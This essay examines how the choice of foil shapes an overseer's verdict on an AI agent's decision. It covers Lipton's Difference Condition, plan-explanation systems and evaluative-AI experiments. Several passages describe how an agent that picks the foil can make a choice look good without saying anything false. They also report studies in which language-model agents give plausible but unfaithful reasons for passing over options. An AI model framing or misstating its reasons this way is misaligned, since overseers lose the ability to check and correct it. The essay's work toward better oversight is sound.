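# Who chooses the foil when an AI agent explains a decision to its overseer

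## What a foil is and how it changes the verdict on a decision

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as editing code, ordering supplies or running a company's servers. The overseer is the person who answers for the many decisions it makes. She can approve, reject or correct what the agent has done or proposes to do, but she rarely has time to retrace its work, so she relies on its explanations.

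Explaining a decision means comparing it with something the agent did not do, which philosophers call the foil. The comparison is often left unstated. The same decision can look wise beside one foil and careless beside another, even when every statement in the explanation is true, so whoever picks the foil can influence the overseer's verdict.

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and drew four findings for people who build AI systems. One was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not simply why P happened. Miller believed that most AI researchers and practitioners were unaware of this at the time.

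### Fact, foil and contrast class

In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, the event the questioner wants explained, and Q is the foil. The usage goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). For a decision, the fact is what the agent did or proposes to do, and the foil is an option it passed over.

A why-question may have more than one foil. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) showed this by shifting the stress in "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "apple", the questioner wants to know why Adam ate that and not some other fruit in the garden. With the stress on "eat", the alternative might be that Adam handed the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but doesn't answer the first. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives that a why-question takes into account its contrast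 class, and argued that the question is incomplete until that class is settled. On his theory, a complete question consists of the fact, the contrast class, and a relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or the events that led up to the fact.

A contrastive question also presupposes that the fact is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant reason exists. If any of these presuppositions is false, the right response is to correct the question.

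Whether a why-question has an answer can depend on its contrast class, the set of cases being compared. Take paresis, a late complication that affects only some people with untreated syphilis. A mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when her other sons do not. The answer is that he had latent untreated syphilis. Now suppose someone who has just learned that everyone in the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis asks why he has paresis when the other members do not. The medical facts are the same, but this question has no answer because the mayor is being compared with people who share his history instead of with his brothers.

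As van Fraassen remarked, speakers seldom spell out the contrast class, because the context makes it clear to everyone present. This works only when they share the context. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's best-known illustration, they don't. A priest asked Willie Sutton, who robbed banks in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, why he did it, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, for example, corner stores. The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, and in other versions a reporter or a gaoler asks the question.

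The question had two foils, each with its own right answer. Sutton's reply is true and would satisfy a fellow robber choosing a target, but it doesn't answer what the priest meant to ask. The priest's foil was implicit, meaning the priest had it in mind but did not state it, and Sutton misidentified it. Everybody notices the mistake in the joke, but an overseer who knows less about the work than the agent does may well miss a similar one.

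*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), gives a plainer example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is acceptable if the alternative was to drink nothing, but not if the alternative was tea. "Because he hates tea" is acceptable if the alternative was tea, but not if it was to drink nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded from the social-science literature that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody chose it deliberately. This includes the output of LIME, a popular tool that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. LIME compares the input with many altered versions of it, and for a text, many of those versions may not be readable language. A user who reads LIME's scores relies on that comparison without having asked for it.

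### The Difference Condition

A good answer to "why P rather than Q?" depends on Q as well as P. Lipton started from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause, but any event has many causes, and most of them wouldn't help the questioner understand it. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why there was a famine that year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than another country that also had a drought. The government's failure to build up food reserves might explain that.

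Lipton's Difference Condition is a rule for choosing which cause to cite when explaining why P happened rather than Q, the foil. The cause of P must have no counterpart in the history of not-Q, the fact that the foil did not occur. For example, Smith's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Jones does not, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of his paresis.

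One alternative to this condition, which Lipton called the exclusion model, is to explain P on its own and then observe that P ruled out Q. The objection is that an explanation of P can work against one foil and fail against another, whereas the model implies that any good explanation of P works equally well against every foil that P ruled out. For example, altitude may explain why a high-altitude specialist beat a runner who struggles in thin air, but not why she beat another high-altitude specialist. An agent follows the exclusion model when it makes a thorough case for what it did and leaves the overseer to infer that the alternatives were worse, so the same objection bears on whether the overseer should accept its explanation.

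The philosopher David Lewis came closer, proposing that the explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His own example was that he went to Monash University in 1979, rather than to Oxford, because Monash had invited him. He also went because he wanted to see good friends, but he had good friends in both places, so that wish does not explain why he chose Monash. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would clearly no longer explain the choice. The Difference Condition correctly excludes Monash's invitation in this case, because Oxford's invitation is its counterpart.

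Lipton acknowledged that the condition is too simple as it stands. It does not define what counts as a counterpart or provide a way to handle several differences when some of them favor the foil, which is normal when a decision has costs and benefits on both sides.

A more recent formal version makes "counterpart" exact by using a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. An explanation consists of two settings of the same variables. The first is their actual setting, which must be part of a cause of the fact. The second is a setting that would have been part of a cause of the foil in a hypothetical version of the situation. The two settings must differ on every variable, which is the Difference Condition. This version requires a causal model that contains the foil.

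### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes and gives the difference that accounts for one over the other. A counterfactual explanation gives a change of input that would have changed the outcome. The two are easy to confuse, in part because writers on causal models call "why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question whenever Q is hypothetical. If a bank's system turns down a loan and informs the applicant that an extra 5,000 a year in income would have changed the result, that explanation is counterfactual. It is useful if she can earn more, but it doesn't explain why the system refused her outright rather than offering a smaller loan.

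Lipton thought that a counterfactual question usually underlies a contrastive one: what would have been different beforehand if P had not happened? An overseer can learn what the agent's decision was sensitive to by asking a counterfactual question, but she needs a contrastive one to learn how the decision compares with a particular alternative.

### One decision against three foils

In this invented example, an agent looks after a company's servers. One weekday evening it takes the customer database offline for a few hours to move it off a worn-out disk. The overseer sees the outage and asks why.

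The agent has four options. Moving the database offline tonight has an expected cost of $12,000, nearly all of it from lost orders. Leaving it where it is has an expected cost of $40,000, because the disk will probably fail at some point and recent records would be lost. Waiting until Sunday has an expected cost of $15,000, made up of $5,000 for an outage on a quiet day and $10,000 for the risk that the disk fails first. Copying the database to the new disk tonight while customers keep using it has an expected cost of $3,000, but the overseer does not know that this is possible.

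| Foil | Cost of the foil | Cost of the decision | Result of deciding as the agent did | How the decision looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it where it is | 40 | 12 | 28 saved | Excellent |
| Wait until Sunday | 15 | 12 | 3 saved | Marginal |
| Copy it live tonight | 3 | 12 | 9 lost | Bad |

The decision's expected cost is 12 in every row. Write *c*(*d*) for that cost and *c*(*f*) for the expected cost of the foil. The overseer sees the difference, *c*(*f*) − *c*(*d*), and whoever picks *f* can set it anywhere from 28 down to −9 without misstating any number. The saving of 3 in the middle row would disappear if the agent had slightly overestimated the risk to the disk, so the verdict there might reasonably go either way.

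The reasons change along with the numbers, as we would expect from the Difference Condition. The agent can cite the worn-out disk to explain why it didn't leave the database alone. The disk doesn't explain why the agent didn't wait until Sunday, because it is equally worn out in both plans, so here the agent has to cite the risk over the next few days. Neither reason explains why it didn't copy the database live, since a live copy tonight would have dealt with the disk just as soon. The reason for that choice (perhaps the agent had a tested script only for the offline move) will not come up in a correct answer to either of the other two questions. A counterfactual explanation need not mention it either. "Had the disk been new, I would have left the database alone" is true, but an overseer could read it and never learn that live copying was an option.

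For the decision to be the best one available, the difference has to be zero or more for every option the agent had, which amounts to checking the decision against the cheapest alternative. A conscientious overseer can still fail to do this. Ours might ask about both of the alternatives she knows, find that the agent's choice beats each of them, and approve it. She does not have live copying in mind at all, a condition that economists call unawareness. If she were only unsure what it would cost, she could ask for an estimate.

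Lipton argued that questions of the form "why this rather than anything else?" tend to be too indeterminate to answer, because there are so many ways for a thing not to happen. Asking one may therefore not help the overseer, even though it in principle puts the cheapest alternative in the contrast class. Lipton's example was a car belching black smoke. A complete account of why it smokes would include many causes that also keep the engine running, and the owner could not tell from it what to repair. The owner does much better by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a complete explanation against every alternative is usually too great a burden for the person who receives it. For a program that sorts news stories into a few categories, they suggest either asking the user for the foil or giving a separate explanation for each category.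 The second option is practical when the list of categories is short, but an agent that runs servers has no such list, so somebody would have to draw one up.

The overseer could also use van Fraassen's device of stressing a word, and ask "Why did you take it *offline*?" This indicates what kind of alternative she means without requiring her to know the specific options. But the agent must then decide which options count, so it chooses the foil instead of the overseer.

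Broadly, four parties or arrangements can set the foil. The overseer can name it from the options she knows. The agent can choose it, either by guessing which alternative she has in mind or by picking one it thinks she should see. A rule can fix it before anyone asks, for instance by requiring a comparison with doing nothing, though "doing nothing" needs a definition. Or a rival can supply it, such as a second AI system or another party with a reason to find the alternative that makes the decision look worst.

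## A planning system that answers the overseer's "why not" questions

In the simplest arrangement, the overseer chooses the foil by asking "why not X?" Researchers in automated planning have worked out how a program can answer by trying X. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A formal model specifies all of this, so someone can change the model to require X, run the planner again and see what a plan with X would look like.

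Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a working system of this kind. The overseer picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the action she wants to ask about. Then:

1. The system turns her question into a constraint, a condition that the original plan does not meet.
2. It adds the constraint to the planning model. Any plan that solves this restricted model also solves the original problem.
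3. The same planner solves the restricted model.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The overseer sees the two plans side by side, with their costs, and with colors marking the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.

The overseer can then question the new plan, and the system adds a second constraint to the first. If Π is the original model and φ₁ and φ₂ are the constraints from her two questions, the planner solves Π × φ₁ after the first question and (Π × φ₁) × φ₂ after the second. She stops when she is satisfied, and may accept the original plan, adopt one of the new ones or reject them all.

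### One question in the warehouse

The paper's running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't set up a shelf while holding a pallet. The two robots can't be at the same shelf at once. In the planner's solution, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and moves out of the way to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

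The overseer notices that Tom stops early on at shelf 6, which holds pallet 2, and leaves without it. She asks why Tom doesn't load the pallet. The system adds to the model a flag that becomes true when Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6, and makes that flag one of the goals, so any valid plan must include the loading. The new plan, which follows the overseer's foil, takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original.

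She can compare the plans to see where the time goes. Tom has to set up shelf 1 empty-handed, go back to shelf 6 for the pallet and then return to shelf 1. Jerry, carrying pallet 1, waits at shelf 5 for eleven minutes because Tom needs shelf 6.

If she changes the question slightly and asks why Tom set up shelf 6 at that moment *rather than* loading pallet 2, she gets a very different answer. The system keeps the plan up to that point, replaces the set-up with the loading, and has the planner continue from there. The planner finds no solution, because both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready and neither could ever put its pallet down. An overseer who asked only this version might conclude that Tom can't deliver the pallet at all, when in fact Tom can, but it takes three and a half minutes longer.

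### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions the system should support, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans. In one a family crossed a river, in another trucks and planes delivered packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions.

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is A used, rather than not used? | 75 |
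| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not used, rather than used? | 17 |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
| Why is A used outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why is A used at this time, rather than a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why is A not used within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

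About 90% of the questions were contrastive questions about the plan, partly because of how the researchers sorted them. If someone asked why an action was in the plan without mentioning an alternative, the researchers read the question as "rather than not doing it", so nearly any "why" question about an action counted as contrastive. The participants also knew the rules of each puzzle, and for two of the three animations the researchers told them to ask only about decisions in the plan. Krarup and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people assessed an agent that played the video game StarCraft. Over 70% of those people's questions began with "what", mostly to get information they lacked. An overseer who has not followed an agent's work may likewise need to ask what it did before she can ask why it did it.

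The most common question, which accounts for half of the contrastive questions about the plans, asks about a step that looks odd without proposing a better one. The system forbids the step and the planner has to find a plan without it, so the overseer does not need to think of an alternative herself. In the warehouse, for example, Tom's final move to shelf 2 looks pointless because both shelves are ready by then. If the overseer asks why it is there, the planner returns a plan that takes 23.502 minutes. Without the move, Tom would block Jerry's way to shelf 1, so Tom has to deliver pallet 2 instead.

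This type of question could therefore help an overseer who is unaware of a serious alternative, such as live copying in the server example. If she asked a planner why it took the database offline rather than not doing so, it would have to search for the best plan without that step. It might then find the live copy, even if its first search missed it. But this works only if whoever wrote the planning model included live copying among the possible actions.

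It also means that the planner completes the foil. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that the foils for a question such as "why is this action not in the plan?" are all the plans that contain the action. They say a good answer lets the questioner verify that the foil either fails to solve the problem or is no better than the original plan. A single slower plan does not establish this for the whole set unless it is the best plan in the set. Krarup and colleagues do not require the planner to find the best one, and no method can do so in every case for problems involving time and quantities. A weak search could therefore make a good suggestion look bad.

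### Did the explanations help?

Krarup and colleagues tested the finished system on 20 volunteers, who imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned its plan for as long as they found it useful. All of them saw each new plan beside the original, but only ten had the full system, which added color coding and highlighted costs. Those ten asked more questions (an average of 5.1, against 3.7) and were more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3).

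Since both groups received new plans, this is evidence for the display rather than for re-planning. The ratings also measured satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without being able to spot a bad plan.

Some participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". In terms of Lipton's Difference Condition, the system supplies both histories but leaves the overseer to find the difference that matters. That is manageable with a dozen steps, as in the warehouse, but would be much harder with hundreds.

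### Foils that the planner handles badly

Re-planning is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about plans from three standard test domains, and for each problem the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. The planner failed to answer 86 of the questions within the time limit, three minutes for most problems. It failed most often on the type of question that people ask most, leaving 30 of 120 unanswered. Some of the forbidden actions may have been indispensable, but the planner did not prove that they were. When a question times out, the overseer does not learn whether her foil is impossible or just hard to plan for.

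On the harder problems, many of the random questions led to a better plan than the original. In one case, replacing a single action shortened a plan of about 256 time units by about 85. So the right answer to "why not X?" is sometimes that X is better and the planner missed it. An overseer would never learn this from a system that only gave reasons for its original plan.

The overseer and the planner must also use the same names for actions and objects, though they may disagree about how long an action takes or which plan is preferable. The overseer can't ask about an action that the model doesn't contain. She also can't directly ask why pallet 1 took so long to reach shelf 6, because the model can't express a limit on the time between two actions. She would have to ask several narrower questions instead. In principle, a suitable series of questions can single out any valid plan, but she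 would have to know which questions to ask.

A subtler problem is that the planner can include the foil without using it. Suppose the overseer asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. In the new plan, Tom detours to shelf 4, sets it up and then carries on much as before, and nobody ever puts anything there. The plan takes 23.004 minutes. The overseer might conclude that using shelf 4 adds three minutes, although the extra time comes only from the detour and setup.

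Krarup and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom carry pallet 1 to shelf 4, unload it, load it again and take it on to shelf 6, for a total of 29.003 minutes. Setting up the shelf was now necessary for the unloading, but the whole stop was still unnecessary. They did not settle how to guarantee that a plan makes sensible use of the overseer's suggestion. They also questioned whether a plan always should, since she may have purposes that are not part of the stated goal.

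### Language models in front of a planner

A menu of question types makes the overseer think in the planner's terms. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, instead put several language-model agents between the overseer and the planner. One translates her question into a formal query, and another puts the result into ordinary language. They added a third to suggest questions because people in a pilot study had trouble coming up with their own.

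This system explains conflicts between goals rather than presenting a second plan. Say a parent wants to cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the two are at the same time. If the plan includes the match and she asks how she can find time to cook, the system tells her she would have to skip the match. The planning software identifies the conflict, and the language model only puts the answer into words.

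In the main study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon from 19 goals, not all of which were compatible. Each goal was worth points, but the planner and the language models had no access to the point values. About half of the participants used the language-model version, and the rest chose from fixed questions and got answers from templates. The two groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language-model group rated the explanations as more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, although this may just mean that keener participants asked more questions and also scored higher.

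Participants took 61.7% of their questions from the system's suggestions, so in most cases a language model had chosen the foil. One popular suggestion was to ask whether any more goals could be added to the plan without giving up the current ones. To answer, the system checks every goal left out of the plan, so the overseer doesn't have to list them. This check is possible when the list of goals is short and fixed. For the study, Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts in advance and did not let participants add goals, so nobody could bring up an alternative that the system didn't already have.

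The translation can also introduce errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether the answers were still faithful to the planner's results after a language model had summarized them.

### What would have happened, and why the agent passed it over

"Why not X?" can be a question about the consequences of X or about the agent's reasons for not choosing it. Re-planning answers only the question about consequences. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not directly address how the planner reached its decision.

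*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers explanations based on the agent's reasons. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses actions from an explicit tree of goals and ways to achieve them, with conditions and preferences attached to the branches. To explain why it did one thing instead of another, the agent finds where the two options diverge and reports the beliefs, goals and preferences that bear on that choice.

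Suppose such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann is not in her office (where there is also coffee) and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the overseer asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had a card, and it preferred using its own. Unlike a planner's second plan, this answer doesn't show how borrowing the card would have turned out.

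Winikoff analyzed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But when participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in another two, with no clear preference in the rest.

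A mismatched foil may account for some of this. In one pancake scenario, the explanation used tossing the pancake as its foil, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had tossing in mind, and recommends letting users name the foil. The systems in these scenarios were behaving correctly, so it is unclear whether short contrastive answers would also raise people's trust in an agent that had made a mistake.

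### When a language model answers in words

Most AI agents today run on language models and have neither a formal planning model nor a goal tree. If the overseer asks such an agent "why not X?", it can just write an answer. It may say that X would have taken longer, but she has no second plan to inspect, and nothing has checked that the claim is true or that X was feasible. The answer also may not be the agent's real reason, because an agent that never considered X can still write a convincing explanation of why it rejected X.

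An overseer can test part of such an answer, because a reason for passing over X usually implies something about what the agent would do in other circumstances. If the server agent says it didn't copy the database live because it had no tested script, it should choose the live copy when it does have one. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran tests of this sort on simpler tasks by asking models for counterfactual explanations of their own answers. The models sometimes struggled to produce these explanations, and even when they succeeded, their predictions often disagreed with the explanations.

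*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a trade-off between input changes that would alter the model's decision and changes that are small enough to be informative. For example, a model that refuses a loan to someone who earns 30,000 a year might give 200,000 as an income it would have approved. That is probably true but not much use to the applicant. If asked for the lowest income it would approve, the model might give 32,000 and then refuse an application with that income. The models did not try to predict their own behavior unprompted, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

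*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that a model's explanations help an observer predict its behavior. In the study, an observer predicts how a model will answer a question similar to one it has already answered, with or without seeing its explanation of the earlier answer. The finding is compatible with the negative results, because an explanation can be a useful guide to a model's general behavior and still be wrong about exactly where its answer would change. An overseer might reasonably use an agent's explanations to anticipate what it will do in similar cases, but be more cautious about believing its account of why it passed over a particular option.

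These three studies test answers to questions rather than choices between actions. Research on agents raises the further possibility that the agent had no reason for passing over X. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted task solutions where agents could find them, and the agents often found a solution without using it. The researchers had a language model classify what each agent wrote after finding a solution, to see whether it had suspected a trap or preferred its own approach. They concluded that agents mostly ignored the solutions rather than rejecting them. If an overseer asked one of these agents why it hadn't used the solution, "I suspected a trap" would sound sensible but would probably be false.

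An agent may also have the information that favors X and still do something else. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines agents in simple grid worlds and compares their actions with estimates of what they believed and how they valued each action. The relevant information was often more reliable than the behavior, and changes in individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the agent's preferred action. An agent could therefore report a belief accurately but be wrong that it explained the choice. But when the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the agent's action followed that reasoning. This suggests that the overseer may learn more from what an agent wrote before it acted than from an explanation it writes afterwards.

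To answer the question about consequences, a language-model agent could try the foil, as the planner does. For instance, the server agent could copy a test database live and report how long it took and whether any orders were lost. The overseer would then have evidence about live copying that did not depend on the agent's account of its own reasons.

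## Decision support in which the overseer picks the options to test

A planner has already chosen a plan when the overseer questions it, so her questions start from that plan. She could instead name an option before the system recommends anything, and ask for the arguments for and against it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes this approach for decisions people make with a computer's help, and calls it evaluative AI.

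Miller imagines two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that option and any others you bring up. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

In Miller's view, most explanation tools, including contrastive ones, are like Bluster. When a system answers "why A rather than B?", A is the system's recommendation, and the answer gives reasons for A and against B. The overseer doesn't hear the case for B and can't ask how B compares with C. Evaluative AI would let her ask about any option or compare any two, so she would pick both the fact and the foil.

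### Why control might reduce overreliance

Overreliance here means accepting a wrong recommendation. Miller blames much of it on fixation, in which people who have seen a recommendation look for support for it and neglect the alternatives. An explanation may not help, because many people barely read it and it is usually about the same option. Without a recommendation to accept, the overseer has to use the evidence.

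Miller also argues that this suits how experts think, because they start from a hunch and then test it. In one study of trainee anesthesiologists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, which Prudence would supply.

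Miller raises several worries about this approach, including that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options is more work than checking one. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. Those conditions might hold when an overseer chooses a new database, but not for the hundreds of small actions an agent takes in a day.

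The system also influences the contrast class. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor decides which to explore. If the tool doesn't highlight the correct diagnosis, she can still ask about it but is less likely to. Miller would also allow a system to suggest options that the person has missed, or to object if it strongly disagrees with their choice. Either could help an overseer who is unaware of a serious alternative, but then the system is choosing the foil. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working skin-cancer tool that gives evidence for and against every diagnosis on its list. The paper leaves a fuller evaluation with medical experts to future work.

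### The weight of evidence

To test the proposal, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, needed a way to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. They used the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x* is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The weight is positive if the feature is more common when *h* is true than when *h* is false, and negative if it is less common. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals the change in the log odds of *h* after learning *x*.

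Suppose a tool sorts houces into low, medium and high prices, all equally common, and that 60% of high-priced houses are new, against 35% of medium-priced and 5% of low-priced ones. Then 20% of the houses that are not high-priced are new, so newness has a weight of ln(0.60/0.20), or about 1.10, for the hypothesis "high". It raises the odds of a high price from 1:2 to 3:2, and the probability from 33% to 60%. Suppose the house also has no fireplace, which is true of 20% of high-priced houses and 50% of the rest. That feature has a weight of ln(0.20/0.50), or about −0.92. If the two features are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.18, and the probability falls to about 38%.

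The overseer picks the hypothesis *h*, but the formula for this measure fixes the foil as "not *h*", which combines all the other hypotheses. Newness has a weight of 0.54 in favor of "high" when the foil is medium-priced houses alone, and 2.48 when it is low-priced houses alone.

### The house-price experiments

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and showed each of them 12 houses, described by six features such as age and location. For each house, participants divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely they thought each was. The model behind the tool was wrong about half of the houses, though participants didn't know this. Le and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

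- **Recommendation:** the model's prediction, with the weights of evidence for it.
- **Explanation only:** the same weights, but without the prediction, so participants did not know which price range the weights were about.
- **Hypothesis-driven:** no prediction, but a dropdown list for viewing the weights for each of the three price ranges.

| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
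|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It penalizes people most for being confident and wrong. The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better scores than both other groups and took no longer.

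Overreliance fell by a large amount in the hypothesis-driven group, but it fell nearly as much in the explanation-only group, which chose no hypotheses. This suggests that hiding the recommendation caused the fall. Participants in the hypothesis-driven group were much less likely than those in the explanation-only group to go against a correct model, but that may be because they saw labeled evidence for all three prices, rather than because they chose what to look at. To separate the two explanations, Le and colleagues would have needed a group that saw all the evidence at once. Participants in the hypothesis-driven group also did not report feeling significantly more in control than those who received recommendations.

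Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Compared with recommendations, the hypothesis-driven version reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If these rates stay the same whatever the model's accuracy, and everyone who rejects a wrong prediction then chooses the right answer, the two effects cancel out when 6.6*q* = 20.6(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of cases the model gets right. This gives *q* ≈ 0.76. Above that accuracy, the hypothesis-driven version would cause more errors than it prevented.

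Le and colleagues also asked 95 new participants to explain their answers in writing. On 10 of the 12 houses, people with the hypothesis-driven version were the most likely to say they had used the evidence. But the evidence could mislead them. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone with this version chose medium, but the right answer was high. An overseer who can look at every hypothesis can still be misled if the evidence for all of them comes from the same mistaken model.

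### An experiment that found no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 personal characteristics of each of four real individuals and estimated the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. One group had no AI help. Other groups received a recommendation, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. The evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

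The evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who received only a recommendation. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, but it also found no sign that it improved them. The evaluative AI group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people working alone.

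Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 opened both sides in every round, which could suggest closer engagement. But they usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other, which looks more like revealing everything on the page than testing a hunch. When describing how they had decided, about half mentioned the AI, about the same as in the groups that saw the evidence automatically.

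### Why the two experiments might disagree

The model's accuracy could explain a good deal. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which left plenty of overreliance to prevent. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, or 75%, almost exactly the break-even point calculated above. If people had relied on it as they did in the house-price experiment, the two effects would have roughly canceled out. The model was also not much better than the participants. Its Brier score was 0.178, and 44% of those working alone beat it.

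The comparison groups differ too. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their results can't show that the hypothesis-driven version was better than no help.

Participants in Kornowicz's version also had fewer options to choose from. An income is either above the median or not, so evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. Participants could decide whether to look at the evidence, but they had no third option to bring up. The house-price tool had three price options, which left some room to explore, although Kornowicz points out that it opened on the evidence for "low", so the system had picked the first hypothesis.

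Each participant in Kornowicz's experiment made only four estimates, so individual scores were noisy. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of about 0.02, the size that Le and colleagues found. Noise could also explain why the evaluative AI group came last, but I would not take the result as evidence for the proposal.

### Newer tests

People can be equally accurate even when they decide in different ways. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others received advice that was right 70% of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A hypothesis-driven group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

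The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts and *F* the share of false ones, the threshold is

*c* = −½ [ *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) ]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a threshold of 0. A more cautious person who accepts 60% and 10% has a threshold of about 0.5.

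All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone. The hypothesis-driven design did not change the threshold significantly, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. When people received a recommendation and could explore alternatives, the threshold still fell by 0.21. This matters for AI agents because the overseer usually learns what the agent proposes to do before asking about alternatives.

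People working alone were cautious to begin with, so when recommendations lowered their threshold, they moved closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on which kind of mistake does more harm, and an overseer who approves irreversible actions would probably want to stay cautious.

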